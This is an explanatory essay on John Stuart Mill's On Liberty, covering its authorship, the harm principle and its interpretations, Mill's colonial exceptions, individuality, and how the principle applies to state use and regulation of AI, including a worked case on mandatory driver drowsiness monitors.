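# Mill's On Liberty and the limits of state power over and through AI

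## What does On Liberty claim?

*On Liberty* (1859), by the British philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), is a classic liberal essay on the power that a society may legitimately exercise over its members. Mill argued that a society may use force or social pressure against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the adult's own good is not reason enough.

Mill states his principle in the first of the book's five chapters. The second, which fills about a third of the book, defends free thought and discussion. *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies four grounds for this defence: a silenced opinion may be true; it may hold part of the truth; even a false opinion keeps true ones from hardening into dogma; and a dogma that nobody challenges loses its meaning. Chapter III, on individuality, extends the case from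 opinions to ways of living. In chapter IV Mill distinguishes what belongs to the individual from what belongs to society, and in chapter V, "Applications", he tests the distinction on cases such as trade, drink, schooling and a contract to become a slave.

### Origin and authorship

Mill wrote a short essay on liberty in 1854 and decided early in 1855 to turn it into a book. He thought the changes of his time were giving society more power over the individual, and he worried that the rule of public opinion would eventually make people alike. He and his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill (1807–1858), went through the text sentence by sentence and planned a last revision for the winter of 1858–59. She died before they could begin it, and he published the book as it stood.

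Only Mill's name appears on the original title page of *On Liberty*, but his dedication called Harriet Taylor Mill "in part the author" of all that was best in his writings and said this book belonged as much to her as to him. One of her early manuscripts supports him. In it, Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2024) reports, she wrote that people have a right to any freedom whose use leaves the happiness of others undisturbed. That is close to the book's central principle, though the book frames it in terms of harm rather than rights and happiness.

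Newer evidence comes from stylometry, which identifies writers by habits they hardly notice, above all how often they use small words such as "and" or "the". In 2022 Christoph Schmidt-Petri, Michael Schefczyk and Lilly Osburg published a stylometric study of *On Liberty* in the journal *Utilitas*. They trained statistical models on texts by Mill, by Taylor Mill and by the two together, then applied them to overlapping sections of the book. As a whole, the book most resembles Mill's other work, but all six analyses identified Taylor Mill as the most likely writer of parts of chapter III. The study attributed chapter II to Mill alone. The models identified his writing much more accurately than hers, since far more of his survives. The team had also labelled most of Mill's earlier *Principles of Political Economy* as joint work, which is open to dispute. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's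 project page on *On Liberty* reports that later runs, with *Principles* assigned to Mill or left out, confirm the result.

In March 2026 Hackett published the first edition of *On Liberty* to name both John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill as authors, as Daily Nous reported in *"On Liberty" Now Officially Has Two Authors* (2026). In the discussion under that report, the philosopher Jonathan Birch objected that the book's dedication cannot be literally true, because Mill claims there that everything he had written for years was equally hers, and the stylometry does not support this. If Birch is right, the case for changing the title page rests on the stylometry alone. Piers Norris Turner, the lead editor, replied that the team takes Mill's testimony very seriously and that the stylometry corroborates it for this book. Schmidt-Petri conceded that the stylometric evidence is not strictly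 compelling because it rests on many assumptions. It seems likely that Taylor Mill had a real share in the writing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harriet Taylor Mill* describes the two contributions as exceedingly difficult to disentangle. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, cites the 2022 study but follows tradition in calling the principle Mill's.

### Why elected government still needs limits

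Mill begins with the history of Greece, Rome and England, where rulers held power by inheritance or conquest. Their subjects regarded that power as necessary but dangerous, and "liberty" meant protection against it. Subjects first won recognition of certain immunities. If a ruler breached these, his subjects had grounds to resist. Later they required the consent of the community, or of a body representing it, for the more important acts of government. When people then demanded elected rulers whom they could dismiss, some began to think that limits on power were no longer needed, because a nation did not need protection against its own will.

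Mill grew up with a version of this argument. His father, James Mill, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that rulers pursue their own interests, and that making rulers accountable to the people they govern would align the two groups' interests.

Mill replies that the people who exercise power are not always those who live under it, so self-government is in practice the government "of each by all the rest". The will of the people means the will of the most numerous or most active part of them, or of those who manage to pass for the majority, and that part may want to oppress the others. Elections make rulers answer to the strongest party, which gives little protection to people outside it.

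Mill argues that a majority can oppress people through law and also through what he calls social tyranny, in which prevailing opinion and custom force people to conform. The penalties of social tyranny are usually milder than a court's, but he thought it in some ways worse because it leaves "fewer means of escape" and reaches further into the details of life. He judged that opinion constrained people more, and law less, in the England of his day than in most of Europe. He thought the English disliked state interference mainly out of an old habit of seeing government as an opposing interest. Once the majority came to see the government's power as its own, he expected law to invade liberty as much as opinion already did.

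Mill thought the English had no rule for deciding when the government should act, so people went by their own preferences. Some called on the government whenever they saw any good to be done, while others would put up with almost any evil rather than give it more to do. He thought the two sides were wrong about equally often.

### The harm principle

Mill proposed what philosophers now call the harm principle, or the liberty principle. It holds that "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over a member of a civilised community against their will is "to prevent harm to others". The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant."

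Mill's principle governs what he calls compulsion and control, which includes the moral coercion of public opinion as well as legal penalties. It applies to a village that shuns a family to force it into church as much as to a parliament that fines the family for staying away. The word "only" makes harm to others a necessary condition for interference but not a sufficient one, since Mill allows that interference may do more harm than it prevents. Interpreters still dispute what counts as harm and whether the person restrained must be the one who would cause it.

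In On Liberty, Mill accepts preventing harm to others as a ground for compelling an adult, but he rejects paternalism and moralism. A law against drunk driving prevents harm to others, because a drunk driver may kill someone else on the road. Paternalism is the restriction of a person's liberty for that person's own good, as when a law fines adults who ride a motorcycle without a helmet in order to protect them from injury. Moralism is the restriction of liberty to enforce morality, whether or not the conduct harms anyone, as when a law forbids two men to sleep together because the legislators think it wrong.

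Mill's test applies to the justification for a law, and one law may have several. A defender of helmet laws can point to the cost of treating head injuries in public hospitals, and a Millian has to weigh that argument because it concerns other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that laws against killing, assault and theft both enforce morality and prevent harm, because much of what makes these acts wrong is the harm they do.

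Under Mill's principle, people may still concern themselves with how others live. If a man is gambling away his savings, his friends may remonstrate with him, reason with him, persuade him or entreat him, but they may not compel him or inflict "any evil" on him if he carries on. Saunders notes that others may offer advice, warnings and exhortations even where the conduct is none of their business. A health ministry may therefore publicise the death rates of smokers as widely as it likes, but it may not fine smokers for the sake of their own health.

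Conduct that is nobody else's business in this sense is self-regarding, meaning that it directly affects only the person who engages in it, or affects others only with their free and informed consent. The word "directly" matters because almost anything a person does may affect others indirectly, an objection Mill takes up later in the book. Mill protects three kinds of liberty. People may think and feel as they choose, and also publish their opinions, which does affect others but is protected for largely the same reasons. They may follow their own tastes and plan of life, even if others think it foolish. And adults may combine with one another for any purpose that harms no one, provided that nobody has forced or deceived them into it. Mill says that no society is free unless it respects these liberties, whatever its form of government.

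### Utility in the largest sense

Mill bases this principle on utility rather than natural rights. He gives up any advantage he could draw from "abstract right, as a thing independent of utility".

Utilitarians judge actions and institutions by their effects on human happiness, with everyone's happiness counting equally. Bentham understood happiness as pleasure and measured pleasures by features such as intensity and duration. Mill thought that pleasures also differ in quality, and that those that draw on a person's higher faculties are worth more. He therefore appeals to "utility in the largest sense", by which he means the lasting interests of human beings as creatures who can develop. For Mill, to have a right is to have something that society ought to protect because doing so serves the general utility.

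Mill is a utilitarian, so he weighs consequences, yet he says that his principle should govern "absolutely". That is hard to reconcile with a case in which forcing a man to stop drinking would make him happier and hurt nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two explicit answers in the book: politicians are self-interested and will abuse a power to act for other people's good, and even honest rulers know a person's good less well than that person does. Both are good reasons to deny the state a general power to restrict people for their own good, but neither explains why it shouldn't restrict the man when doing so really would make him better off.

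Mill's argument against paternalism also depends on his view of happiness, in which using one's own judgement is a large part of living well. If that view is right, anyone who improves a man's life by overriding his choices also takes away some of the good they meant to give. This makes successful paternalism much harder, though not impossible. Mill himself makes one exception to letting people choose, which is that he would not let them sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that is the reason for leaving them to choose. His opposition to paternalism is therefore best read as a very strong presumption. It rests on claims about rulers, about who knows what, and about what happiness consists of, and someone who doubts those claims has less reason to accept it.

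### Who falls outside the principle

Mill meant the principle only for "human beings in the maturity of their faculties". It excludes children and young people below the legal age, since others must protect them from their own actions as well as from injury. If liberty were good in itself, children would have a claim to it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, liberty has value for Mill only where a person can deliberate and choose, so the ban on paternalism also lapses for adults in whom that capacity is very limited.

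He then applied the same reasoning to whole peoples. Despotism, he wrote, is "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", so long as the ruler aims to improve them and succeeds. The principle begins to apply when a people can improve through free and equal discussion. Mill thought every nation he was concerned with in the book had reached that point long before.

In his view, India had not. He worked for 35 years in the offices from which the East India Company governed India, and Vinay Lal, in *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos*, complains that biographers and scholars have been reluctant to ask how those years relate to his views on liberty. The theory behind the exclusion was common at the time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on colonialism explains, many European writers held that societies pass from hunting through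 herding and farming to commerce, and from savagery to civilisation as they do so. Mill believed that only a commercial society gives people the conditions for governing themselves, so foreign rule could seem to benefit people whose society had not reached that stage.

*Tolerant Imperialism* (Tunick, 2006) summarises and answers Mill's critics. Bhikhu Parekh accuses Mill of being ready to impose a single vision of the good life by force. Uday Mehta argues that Mill treated Indians as children and never saw that they already had a complete way of life. Tunick replies that by civilising a people Mill meant establishing the rule of law and habits of cooperation, that Mill did not want to turn Indians into Englishmen, and that he tolerated Indian practices he considered illiberal. *Millian Liberalism and Colonial Oppression* also defends Mill against Parekh.

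Tunick reasonably answers the charge of forced assimilation. He is less convincing when he denies that Mill waived the liberty principle for the uncivilised, because Mill writes in chapter I that liberty "has no application" before a people reaches the required stage. Tunick also distinguishes the kind of government Mill defended from actual British rule in India. The East India Company's rice monopolies, for instance, contributed to the famine of 1770, which killed a third of Bengal's population.

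Mill himself had doubts about colonial rule. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he argued that foreigners know too little of local conditions to govern well, feel little sympathy for the people under them, side with their own countrymen in disputes, and often go abroad to get rich quickly. He proposed a corps of trained, salaried administrators as the remedy. The entry on colonialism counts this as a failure, since he could not explain what would make officials govern well if they did not answer to the people they ruled. Late in life he grew more pessimistic, alarmed by settler violence in New Zealand, India and the West Indies. The gap is serious for his theory because he had warned in the opening chapter of *On Liberty* against trusting rulers with unlimited power, even when voters could remove them. Yet he accepted despotism in India by rulers whom no Indian could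 remove, and he left those rulers to judge when their subjects were ready for liberty.

### Where AI comes in

Mill's argument applies to AI in two ways. First, a state may use AI to watch people, predict what they will do, decide on their benefits or permits, and influence their choices. For each use, a Millian has to ask whether it amounts to compulsion and control and, if so, whether it prevents harm to others. Second, a state may restrict the AI tools that adults want to use. A Millian then has to ask whether the restriction protects other people or only the user.

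## What counts as harm, and how is the principle applied?

Mill calls his principle "very simple", but a legislator who wants to apply it to a proposed law has to answer at least four questions. Mill never sets them out as a list. They follow from remarks in different chapters of *On Liberty*, and it helps to ask them in this order:

1. Does the measure compel anyone? If it only informs, advises or warns, the harm principle does not stand in its way.
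2. Is the person under compulsion a competent adult? If not, others may protect that person from their own choices.
3. Would the measure prevent harm, or a definite risk of harm, to other people who have not consented to it? If not, the state may not impose it, however foolish the conduct.
4. Would the measure do more good than harm? If not, the state should hold back even though it has the right to act.

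Compulsion by neighbours is harder to recognise than compulsion by a court. Mill lets people avoid a man whose drinking disgusts them, and even warn their friends about him, because they are only using their own liberty. They may not parade their avoidance or try to make him suffer. The man may lose most of his companions either way, but in Mill's view he has grounds for complaint only if others inflict the loss as a punishment.

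The harm principle covers risk as well as actual harm, since a law that applied only when harm was certain would usually come too late. Mill asks for a "definite risk of damage" but does not say how large the risk must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the required probability should fall as the possible harm grows. A one in a thousand chance of an explosion in a block of flats could then justify a rule that the same chance of a scratched door could not. Consent also matters. A boxer whose opponent breaks his nose has been harmed, but he cannot fairly complain because he accepted the risk when he entered the ring.

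### Harm is necessary but not sufficient

Mill's main example of harm that does not justify interference is loss in fair competition. If a hundred people sit a competitive examination for ten posts, ninety lose time, effort and a post they had reason to hope for, and the winners gain from that loss. Society accepts this because people in general do better when everyone may compete, and it intervenes only against fraud, treachery or force.

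Interference may also do more harm than it prevents, as a law against lies between friends would if it brought the police into every private quarrel. Some people also behave better when trusted than when controlled. Mill also holds that some hurtful acts deserve punishment by public opinion rather than by law, because they show too little consideration for others but violate nobody's rights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Mill the view that harm always gives the state a reason to regulate, though other reasons may outweigh it. This makes the principle less complete than he claimed. It rules out certain reasons for a law, but a legislator who has established harm still needs another standard to decide whether the law is a good one. For Mill, that standard is utility.

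### Damage to interests or violation of rights?

Interpreters disagree about whether the losing candidates were harmed. On the broadest account, a person suffers harm whenever something damages their interests and leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A shopkeeper bankrupted by a cheaper rival has suffered harm in this sense, and so has a translator whose clients all move to an AI system.

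The narrower account preferred in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines harm as damage to an interest that the person has a right to. A job candidate has a right to a fair chance but not to the job itself, so losing fairly is not a harm. David Brink and Mark Tunick both read Mill this way. They can point to chapter IV, where Mill says that people must not injure those interests of others which "ought to be considered as rights".

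Ben Saunders replies in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* that violating a right is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Mill used the losing candidates to show that damage does not always justify interference, and the example would be pointless if they had suffered no harm. Saunders also notes that Tunick omits the word "first" when quoting the passage about rights, which begins a list. The next item is a duty to bear one's share of the work of protecting society, and Mill then turns to acts that hurt others without violating their rights. Since Mill lets public opinion punish those acts, and his principle covers punishment by opinion, they must count as harms. Piers Norris Turner, the lead editor of the 2026 edition, had criticised rights-based accounts, among others, in 2014.

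Saunders reads the text more convincingly. The rights-based account also has a problem, because Mill defines rights by what society ought to protect. If harm means the violation of a right, a legislator has to decide what society ought to protect before knowing whether anyone has been harmed, but the principle was supposed to help with that decision.

The drawback of the broader account is that far more conduct counts as harm, so more depends on the final weighing of good against bad. In most cases the two accounts lead to the same result, and neither would fine the successful candidate. They differ when competition stops serving the general interest. Saunders's account then allows society to restrict it at once, whereas the rights-based account requires someone to show first that the losers had a right to protection.

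### Harm and offence

Both accounts have to distinguish harm from offence, or the principle would protect very little. Mill considers a country whose Muslim majority wants to ban pork because it finds eating pork revolting and sincerely believes that God forbids it. The ban would not be religious persecution, since no religion requires anyone to eat pork. Mill concludes that the only tenable objection is that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes.

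He then turns to Spain, where the law allowed only Catholic worship and most people regarded any other kind as a gross insult to God. Mill thought his English readers, who would have condemned that law, could not do so consistently while they claimed the right to suppress whatever offended them at home. A bigot's annoyance at someone's faith counts for less than the believer's attachment to it, just as a thief's wish to take a purse counts for less than the owner's wish to keep it.

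The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes offence as comparatively minor and short-lived, while harm sets back something important in a person's life. An insult shouted once in the street offends, but the same words repeated in a campaign of abuse that drives someone out of a job do lasting damage to that person's interests. A Millian can treat the campaign as harm without appealing to anyone's disgust.

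Mill also says that the law may prohibit some acts in public that it must leave alone in private, because in public they become offences against decency. This exception is hard to defend, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it impossible to reconcile with his general position. If publicity matters only because onlookers dislike what they see, the majority in the pork example could ask for the same exception.

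Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who developed Mill's ideas in a four-volume work on the criminal law, accepted that the state may regulate some offensive conduct. He proposed weighing how serious the offence is and how easily people can avoid it against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it and what other outlets that person has. Sex on a crowded bus would fail this test, since the passengers cannot get away and the couple could go home. An obscene novel would pass because nobody has to open it. The rule is sensible, but it departs from Mill by allowing compulsion on a ground other than harm.

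### Must the person restrained be the one who causes the harm?

Mill's central sentence permits the use of power "to prevent harm to others" but does not say whose conduct must be causing the harm. Scholars since the 1970s have read it in two ways. On the harm-causation reading, which D. G. Brown set out in 1972, the state may interfere only with conduct that itself causes harm to others. On the harm-prevention reading, which David Lyons defended in 1979, the state may interfere with any conduct if doing so prevents harm to others. Suppose the police, looking for a kidnapper, order a telephone company to hand over his location. The company did not commit the kidnapping, so the order is easy to justify on Lyons's reading but difficult to justify on Brown's.

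Brown had good reason to want the narrower rule, because if preventing harm were enough, the state could punish an innocent person to frighten someone else out of a crime. Mill's remark that the conduct must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else" also suggests that the principle concerns the person who does the harm.

Other passages support the harm-prevention reading. Mill says that the law may compel people to give evidence in court, to bear a fair share of the common defence, and to save a life or protect a defenceless person from ill-treatment. If a passer-by watches a child drown in a shallow pond, it is not obvious that he made the child worse off, because the child would also have drowned had he been somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that drowning harms the child, whoever is to blame, and that a law requiring easy rescues prevents this harm.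 On the harm-prevention reading, such a law is therefore consistent with Mill's principle.

Mill says that a person may cause evil by inaction, which gives some support to the harm-causation reading. Tunick, who revived that reading in 2024, argues that a witness who stays silent may cause harm directly, because a dangerous suspect goes free and the people who sought justice have to live with the threat. A tax evader likewise leaves everyone else with a larger share to pay. Tunick has more difficulty explaining rescue, and suggests that society may have given a drowning person a right to help. These explanations preserve the reading by stretching the idea of a cause. If a silent witness counts as the cause of a victim's anxiety, the harm-causation reading permits much of what it was meant to exclude.

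Tunick adds a stricter condition, that the person restrained must be the proximate cause of the harm, with no other person's free choice coming in between. He relies partly on Mill's opposition to the Contagious Diseases Acts, which subjected suspected prostitutes to medical examination but not their clients; Saunders answers that Mill objected to singling out the women and did not rule out examining both. Saunders then collects cases in which Mill would punish someone further back in the chain:

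- A policeman drunk on duty deserves punishment, although it is presumably the thieves who commit the thefts he fails to stop.
- A person who instigates the killing of a tyrant may be punishable if an attempt follows and the two are probably connected.
- In a letter of 1868 Mill called for stronger action against receivers of stolen goods, since without them nobody could make a living from theft.

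Tunick could reply that the drunk policeman directly deprives people of protection they had a right to expect, and Saunders allows for this. But the cases of the receivers and the instigator are difficult to explain away. Saunders concludes that they count against the rule about proximate causes but do not prove that Lyons is right, because Mill might have accepted interference with anyone who is part of the sequence of events that ends in harm.

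The harm-prevention reading seems the better account of Mill, mainly because it explains why people may be compelled to rescue others and to testify. But it needs a limit, and Mill provides one. He holds that making people answer for the harm they do is the rule, while making them answer for harm they fail to prevent is an exception that only clear and grave cases justify. Brown's worry about punishing the innocent must then be addressed when weighing good against harm, which gives the innocent less secure protection. The legal philosopher Tadros (2011) sees some truth in requiring that criminal conduct be harmful and in requiring that criminalising it prevent harm, but accepts neither requirement as a valid principle for the criminal law.

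Taxes raise a problem for both readings. One person's refusal to pay makes no noticeable difference to anyone, so it is hard to say that the refusal causes harm or that collecting the money prevents any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that Mill meant to protect only basic liberties, such as conscience, association and the choice of a way of life. The state could then tax people for schools and drains without showing that each payment prevents a harm.

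### Does any conduct affect only the person who engages in it?

In 1873 the English jurist James Fitzjames Stephen attacked the distinction between acts that affect only oneself and acts that affect others, on which Mill's principle depends. He argued that everything people do affects or may affect others, which leaves no self-regarding acts for the principle to protect. Mill had already stated this objection generously in chapter IV of *On Liberty*. According to the objection, a man who ruins himself also hurts his dependants, reduces the community's wealth, may become a burden on others and sets a bad example.

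Mill grants nearly all of this. He replies that the law should step in only when someone has broken a specific duty, or caused definite damage or a definite risk of it. If a father drinks away the money for his children's food, the state may punish him for failing to support them, but not for drinking. He would be just as guilty if he had put the money into the most prudent investment. Nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman may be punished for being drunk on duty, because he has undertaken to stay sober. Where conduct breaches no such duty and does not perceptibly hurt any other identifiable person, Mill calls the injury to society "contingent", and he thinks society can bear it for the sake of freedom.

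Mill also makes some practical arguments. Society has a person's whole childhood to teach prudence, so it is to blame if many adults never learn any. People who see a bad example usually see its bad results too. And a majority is better at judging how others may treat it than how others should live, because in the first case it knows the interests at stake.

This reply preserves the distinction by redefining self-regarding conduct, which no longer has to be free of effects on others, since almost no conduct is. A court can instead ask whether a particular duty or a particular person's interests are at stake. The weakness is that legislators can create duties. A parliament that declared a duty to stay fit for work could bring drinking, climbing and late nights under the law. Mill saw this danger. He said that if the state must punish adults for neglecting themselves, he would rather it did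 so openly for their own sake than on the pretence that they owed society their fitness. This objection exposes the pretence but doesn't provide a general method for telling real duties from invented ones.

Stephen would have objected to any way of drawing the line, because he thought the law could punish vice for its own sake. *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* describes the criminal law as in part a persecution of the grosser forms of vice, and holds that punishing force and fraud also gratifies the hatred such acts arouse in healthy minds. Mill's answer is the comparison with Spain. Anyone who claims the power to suppress wickedness must expect others to use it on whatever they consider wicked.

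### Can anything be described as harmful?

A more recent objection arises from the principle's success, since both sides of many debates now argue in terms of harm. In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, Harcourt (1999) observed that Americans who wanted to restrict drinking, pornography or prostitution had largely stopped calling these things immoral and begun calling them harmful. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their bars and liquor stores. The mayor, Richard Daley, spoke of home values and the quality of life, and denied that anyone was trying to impose prohibition. In New York, Rudolph Giuliani defended the strict policing of graffiti and public drinking on the ground that minor disorder leads to murder and robbery. Opponents of such laws changed their arguments too, from calling marijuana use a victimless crime to arguing that the war on drugs itself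 caused harm.

Harcourt concluded that the harm principle no longer limits anything. It sets a threshold that almost every proposal can now meet, because almost every activity does some harm to somebody. The real disputes are about which harms are worse, and the principle doesn't help settle them. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, went further and proposed retiring it from public debate because it gives advocates an unearned rhetorical advantage. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, examined a range of welfare-based and moral definitions of harm and argued that none yields a plausible principle.

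Mill answered an early form of this tactic. The secretary of an association campaigning to ban alcohol claimed that the liquor trade invaded his "social rights" because it created disorder, produced misery that he paid taxes to relieve, and endangered his moral development. Mill replied that this amounted to a right to have everybody else behave exactly as they ought, and that such a right could justify any violation of liberty. His reply defeats the complaint about moral development, but it is much weaker against the complaint about disorder, which may be true of a particular bar.

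Harcourt argues that checking claims of harm more carefully is not enough because, in his view, the idea of harm alone never set the limits on state power. To set them, Mill also relied on the value of human self-development, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on the evil of human suffering, and Feinberg on autonomy and equal respect. When liberals of the 1960s went back to Mill's short formula, they left these values out, and conservatives could then apply the formula to harms they identified themselves.

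This criticism is persuasive against the formula, but much less so against Mill's full position, which requires definite damage to people who have not consented and then a judgement about utility. Checking the facts is also a stronger reply than Harcourt suggests. He had himself repeated a well-known study of disorder and crime, and he acknowledges that readers could take his results to mean that nobody had established the harm. Such a study can undermine the claim that graffiti leads to robbery, but not the claim that graffiti is sinful.

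Mill's view of the Chicago votes would probably have depended on the bar. He wanted the authorities to license drinking places and to withdraw the licence after repeated breaches of the peace. He also held that banning the sale of alcohol to stop people drinking infringes the buyer's liberty. Closing a bar with a record of fights therefore passes his test, but closing every liquor shop in the district requires evidence that the quiet ones do harm too. Even with good evidence, someone has to decide how to weigh a neighbour's sleep against a drinker's evening. Feinberg admitted that legislators have only their own fallible judgement for such comparisons, and Harcourt is right that the principle cannot help with them.

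### A worked case: the drowsy driver

Suppose a legislature requires an AI monitor in every car. A camera tracks the driver's eyelids and head, and software uses the images to estimate how sleepy the driver is. The monitor sounds an alarm, then stops the car if the driver keeps nodding off. Anyone who drives with the monitor switched off pays a fine.

On public roads, the alarm alone would be a warning, but the forced stop and the fine are compulsion. Most of the people they affect are competent adults, so the state needs a reason that concerns others. It has one because a driver who falls asleep at speed can kill people in other cars who never agreed to the risk. Anyone who drives on a shared road also has a duty to stay awake, much as the policeman has a duty to stay sober.

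The law also applies to drivers who are wide awake and endanger nobody. The harm-prevention reading permits this if the rule as a whole prevents crashes. The harm-causation reading must be refined to permit it. Saunders notes that a refined version would let the state prohibit a type of act that tends to cause harm, even if some acts of that type are harmless. Driving without a monitor could count as such a type if monitors do prevent crashes.

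Weighing good against harm also starts with whether the monitors work. Monitors that mistook sunglasses or naturally heavy eyelids for sleep would punish careful drivers, and a car that stopped without warning on a motorway might cause the crash it was meant to prevent. The price of the monitors matters too, and so does what happens to the images. A monitor that deletes them within seconds harms drivers much less than one that sends them to the police or an insurer. The law probably passes this test if the device is accurate and does not share its images, but it fails if the device is unreliable, even though the danger to others is the same.

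A farmer who drives alone at night across her own fenced land is still a competent adult, and a fine would still be compulsion, but there is nobody for her to hit. Stephen would point to her grieving family, the ambulance crew and the hospital bill. Mill would let the state enforce her duty to support her children, but he would treat the rest as contingent injury. The state may tell her how often tired drivers die, but it may not fine her for ignoring the advice. If a public footpath crosses the land, the risk to walkers is again a reason for the law. The risk to a friend who knows how tired she is and freely chooses to ride with her is not.

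The truck driver's drowsiness complicates the case. In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill says that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the officer should only warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that keeps him from thinking properly. A driver who is falling asleep is close to that state. A device that woke her, or stopped the truck once she was asleep, would do what she presumably wants.

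But the fine penalises an earlier decision to leave the monitor off, which she may have made at breakfast, fully awake and aware of the danger. If she understood the risk, the harm principle protects her refusal. A defender of the law could argue that Mill protects only basic liberties, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives driving without a seat belt as an example of a liberty that matters less to the kind of person one becomes. That reading is hard to reconcile with Mill's statement that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds. The legislature could avoid the dispute by requiring the monitor to run on public roads and letting owners switch it off on land where they endanger only themselves.

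## Why does individuality matter, and does AI weaken it?

The harm principle lets the farmer drive drowsy across her own land, but it does not explain why a society should value her freedom to do so. Mill explains this in chapter III of *On Liberty*, where he defends individuality. He means using one's own faculties to form one's own character, opinions and plan of life.

Mill extends his case for free opinion to ways of living. People make mistakes, and most of what they believe is at best half true, so they need different opinions to compare. He thinks they need different ways of living for the same reason. Nobody can learn from argument alone whether life in a commune, or at sea, or without marriage is a good one, so somebody has to try it. Mill calls such trials experiments in living, and he would let people make them at their own risk as long as they do not injure others. He accepts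 that actions should not be as free as opinions. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says so to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

### Faculties grow only by use

Mill sees custom as a record of what other people have learned from experience, and he wants the young to study it. But he gives adults several reasons not to follow it blindly. The people who formed the custom may have had too narrow an experience, or they may have misread it. Even if their conclusion is right for most people, it may not suit a particular person. And even a good custom that suits a person does nothing to develop them if they follow it only because it is the custom. Perception, judgement and moral preference, like muscles, improve only when people use them, and people use them only when they make a choice.

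Suppose a woman becomes a pharmacist because her mother and grandmother were pharmacists. She may be good at the job and happy in it. But if she never asked whether she wanted it, she needed no faculty except what Mill calls the "ape-like one of imitation". If she had considered other careers and then chosen pharmacy, she would have had to observe, foresee, judge, and hold to her decision, which would have given her more practice in running her own life.

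Mill adds a thought experiment that has become less far-fetched since 1859. Suppose machines, "automatons in human form", could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases in court and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the poorly developed human beings of his own day with them. The houses would still be built and the corn grown, but Mill counts people themselves as the most important thing that human life produces, and a society of automatons would have stopped producing them. His argument is against judging a society only by how much work gets done. It does not count against a machine that brings in the harvest, since the farmer may put the free time to good use.

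People also differ. Mill says a man cannot get boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is harder. A routine that keeps one person alert and cheerful crushes another. So even a wise and kindly authority would serve most people badly if it picked one way of life for everyone. Following the Prussian scholar and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt, Mill holds that human development requires both freedom and "variety of situations". A young man in a town where everybody works at the same factory and reads the same newspaper may be perfectly free and still have little to choose from.

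Other people benefit too, because they can watch the experiments and copy those that succeed. Mill admits that few would improve on established practice, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. Even the failures keep older customs from becoming mechanical, because people who meet an alternative have to remember why they follow their own. Mill attributes Europe's progress to the many different paths its peoples had taken, and claims that China had stood still for thousands of years because its institutions taught everyone the same maxims. This history is crude, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

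### Is individuality good in itself?

Mill thinks individuality is good both in itself and for its effects. He complains that most people see no "intrinsic worth" in spontaneity, and he calls individuality one of the principal ingredients of happiness. Since an ingredient of happiness is part of happiness, a utilitarian has to count individuality directly, whatever else it leads to. After arguing that individuality is the same thing as development, Mill says he could stop there. He goes on to its social benefits mainly to show readers who do not want liberty for themselves what they gain by allowing it to others.

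Individuality can be valuable to a person without contributing to society's progress. Mill would defend a hermit even if his way of life taught nobody anything. Mill says that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, that person's own way of arranging life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself. If researchers could one day use AI to predict how different ways of life turn out, society would have less need of people who try them, but the hermit would have just as strong a claim to live in his own way.

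Mill praises variety, but he also has firm views about which characters are best. He admires strong desires controlled by a strong will, and says that someone whose impulses are not their own has no more character than a steam engine. He says the Calvinist ideal of obedience produces a "pinched and hidebound" type of human being. He grants that it may be better to be John Knox, the stern Scottish reformer, than Alcibiades, the brilliant and self-indulgent Athenian, but he thinks it better still to be Pericles, the statesman who combined self-assertion with self-command. A contented nun who has given up her will to God could fairly complain that Mill tolerates her life but ranks it low.

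Parekh's accusation that Mill would impose a single vision of the good life by force does not fit this chapter, where Mill says that the power to compel others corrupts even a genius who uses it. A milder charge is that he has one ideal of character and recommends liberty as the way to spread it. Mill can reply that his ideal concerns how people come to hold a way of life and leaves the choice of it open. He prefers following custom intelligently to following it blindly, and a nun who weighed the alternatives before taking her vows used every faculty he lists. But this reply fits her decision to enter the convent better than the forty years of obedience afterwards, when, by his own account, her judgement would weaken from lack of use.

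The charge is therefore partly right, because Mill does think a life that someone has thought about is better than one they have not. Anyone who rejects this ideal may see nothing wrong with a cheerful man who lets a chatbot make all his decisions. They would still have to consider Mill's other arguments, that standard advice may not suit an unusual person and that a society learns less when everyone takes the same advice.

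### Losing individuality without coercion

The harm principle limits compulsion, but people can lose their individuality when nobody compels them. Mill describes his contemporaries as asking what people of their station usually do, instead of what they would prefer themselves. He thinks it never occurs to them to have a preference of their own, so they are not suppressing one to fit in. Several of the causes he lists are things he otherwise welcomed, such as wider schooling, easier travel and the growth of trade, which all lead people to read, see and hope for the same things. The result does not look like stagnation, because fashions may change once or twice a year, provided everybody changes together.

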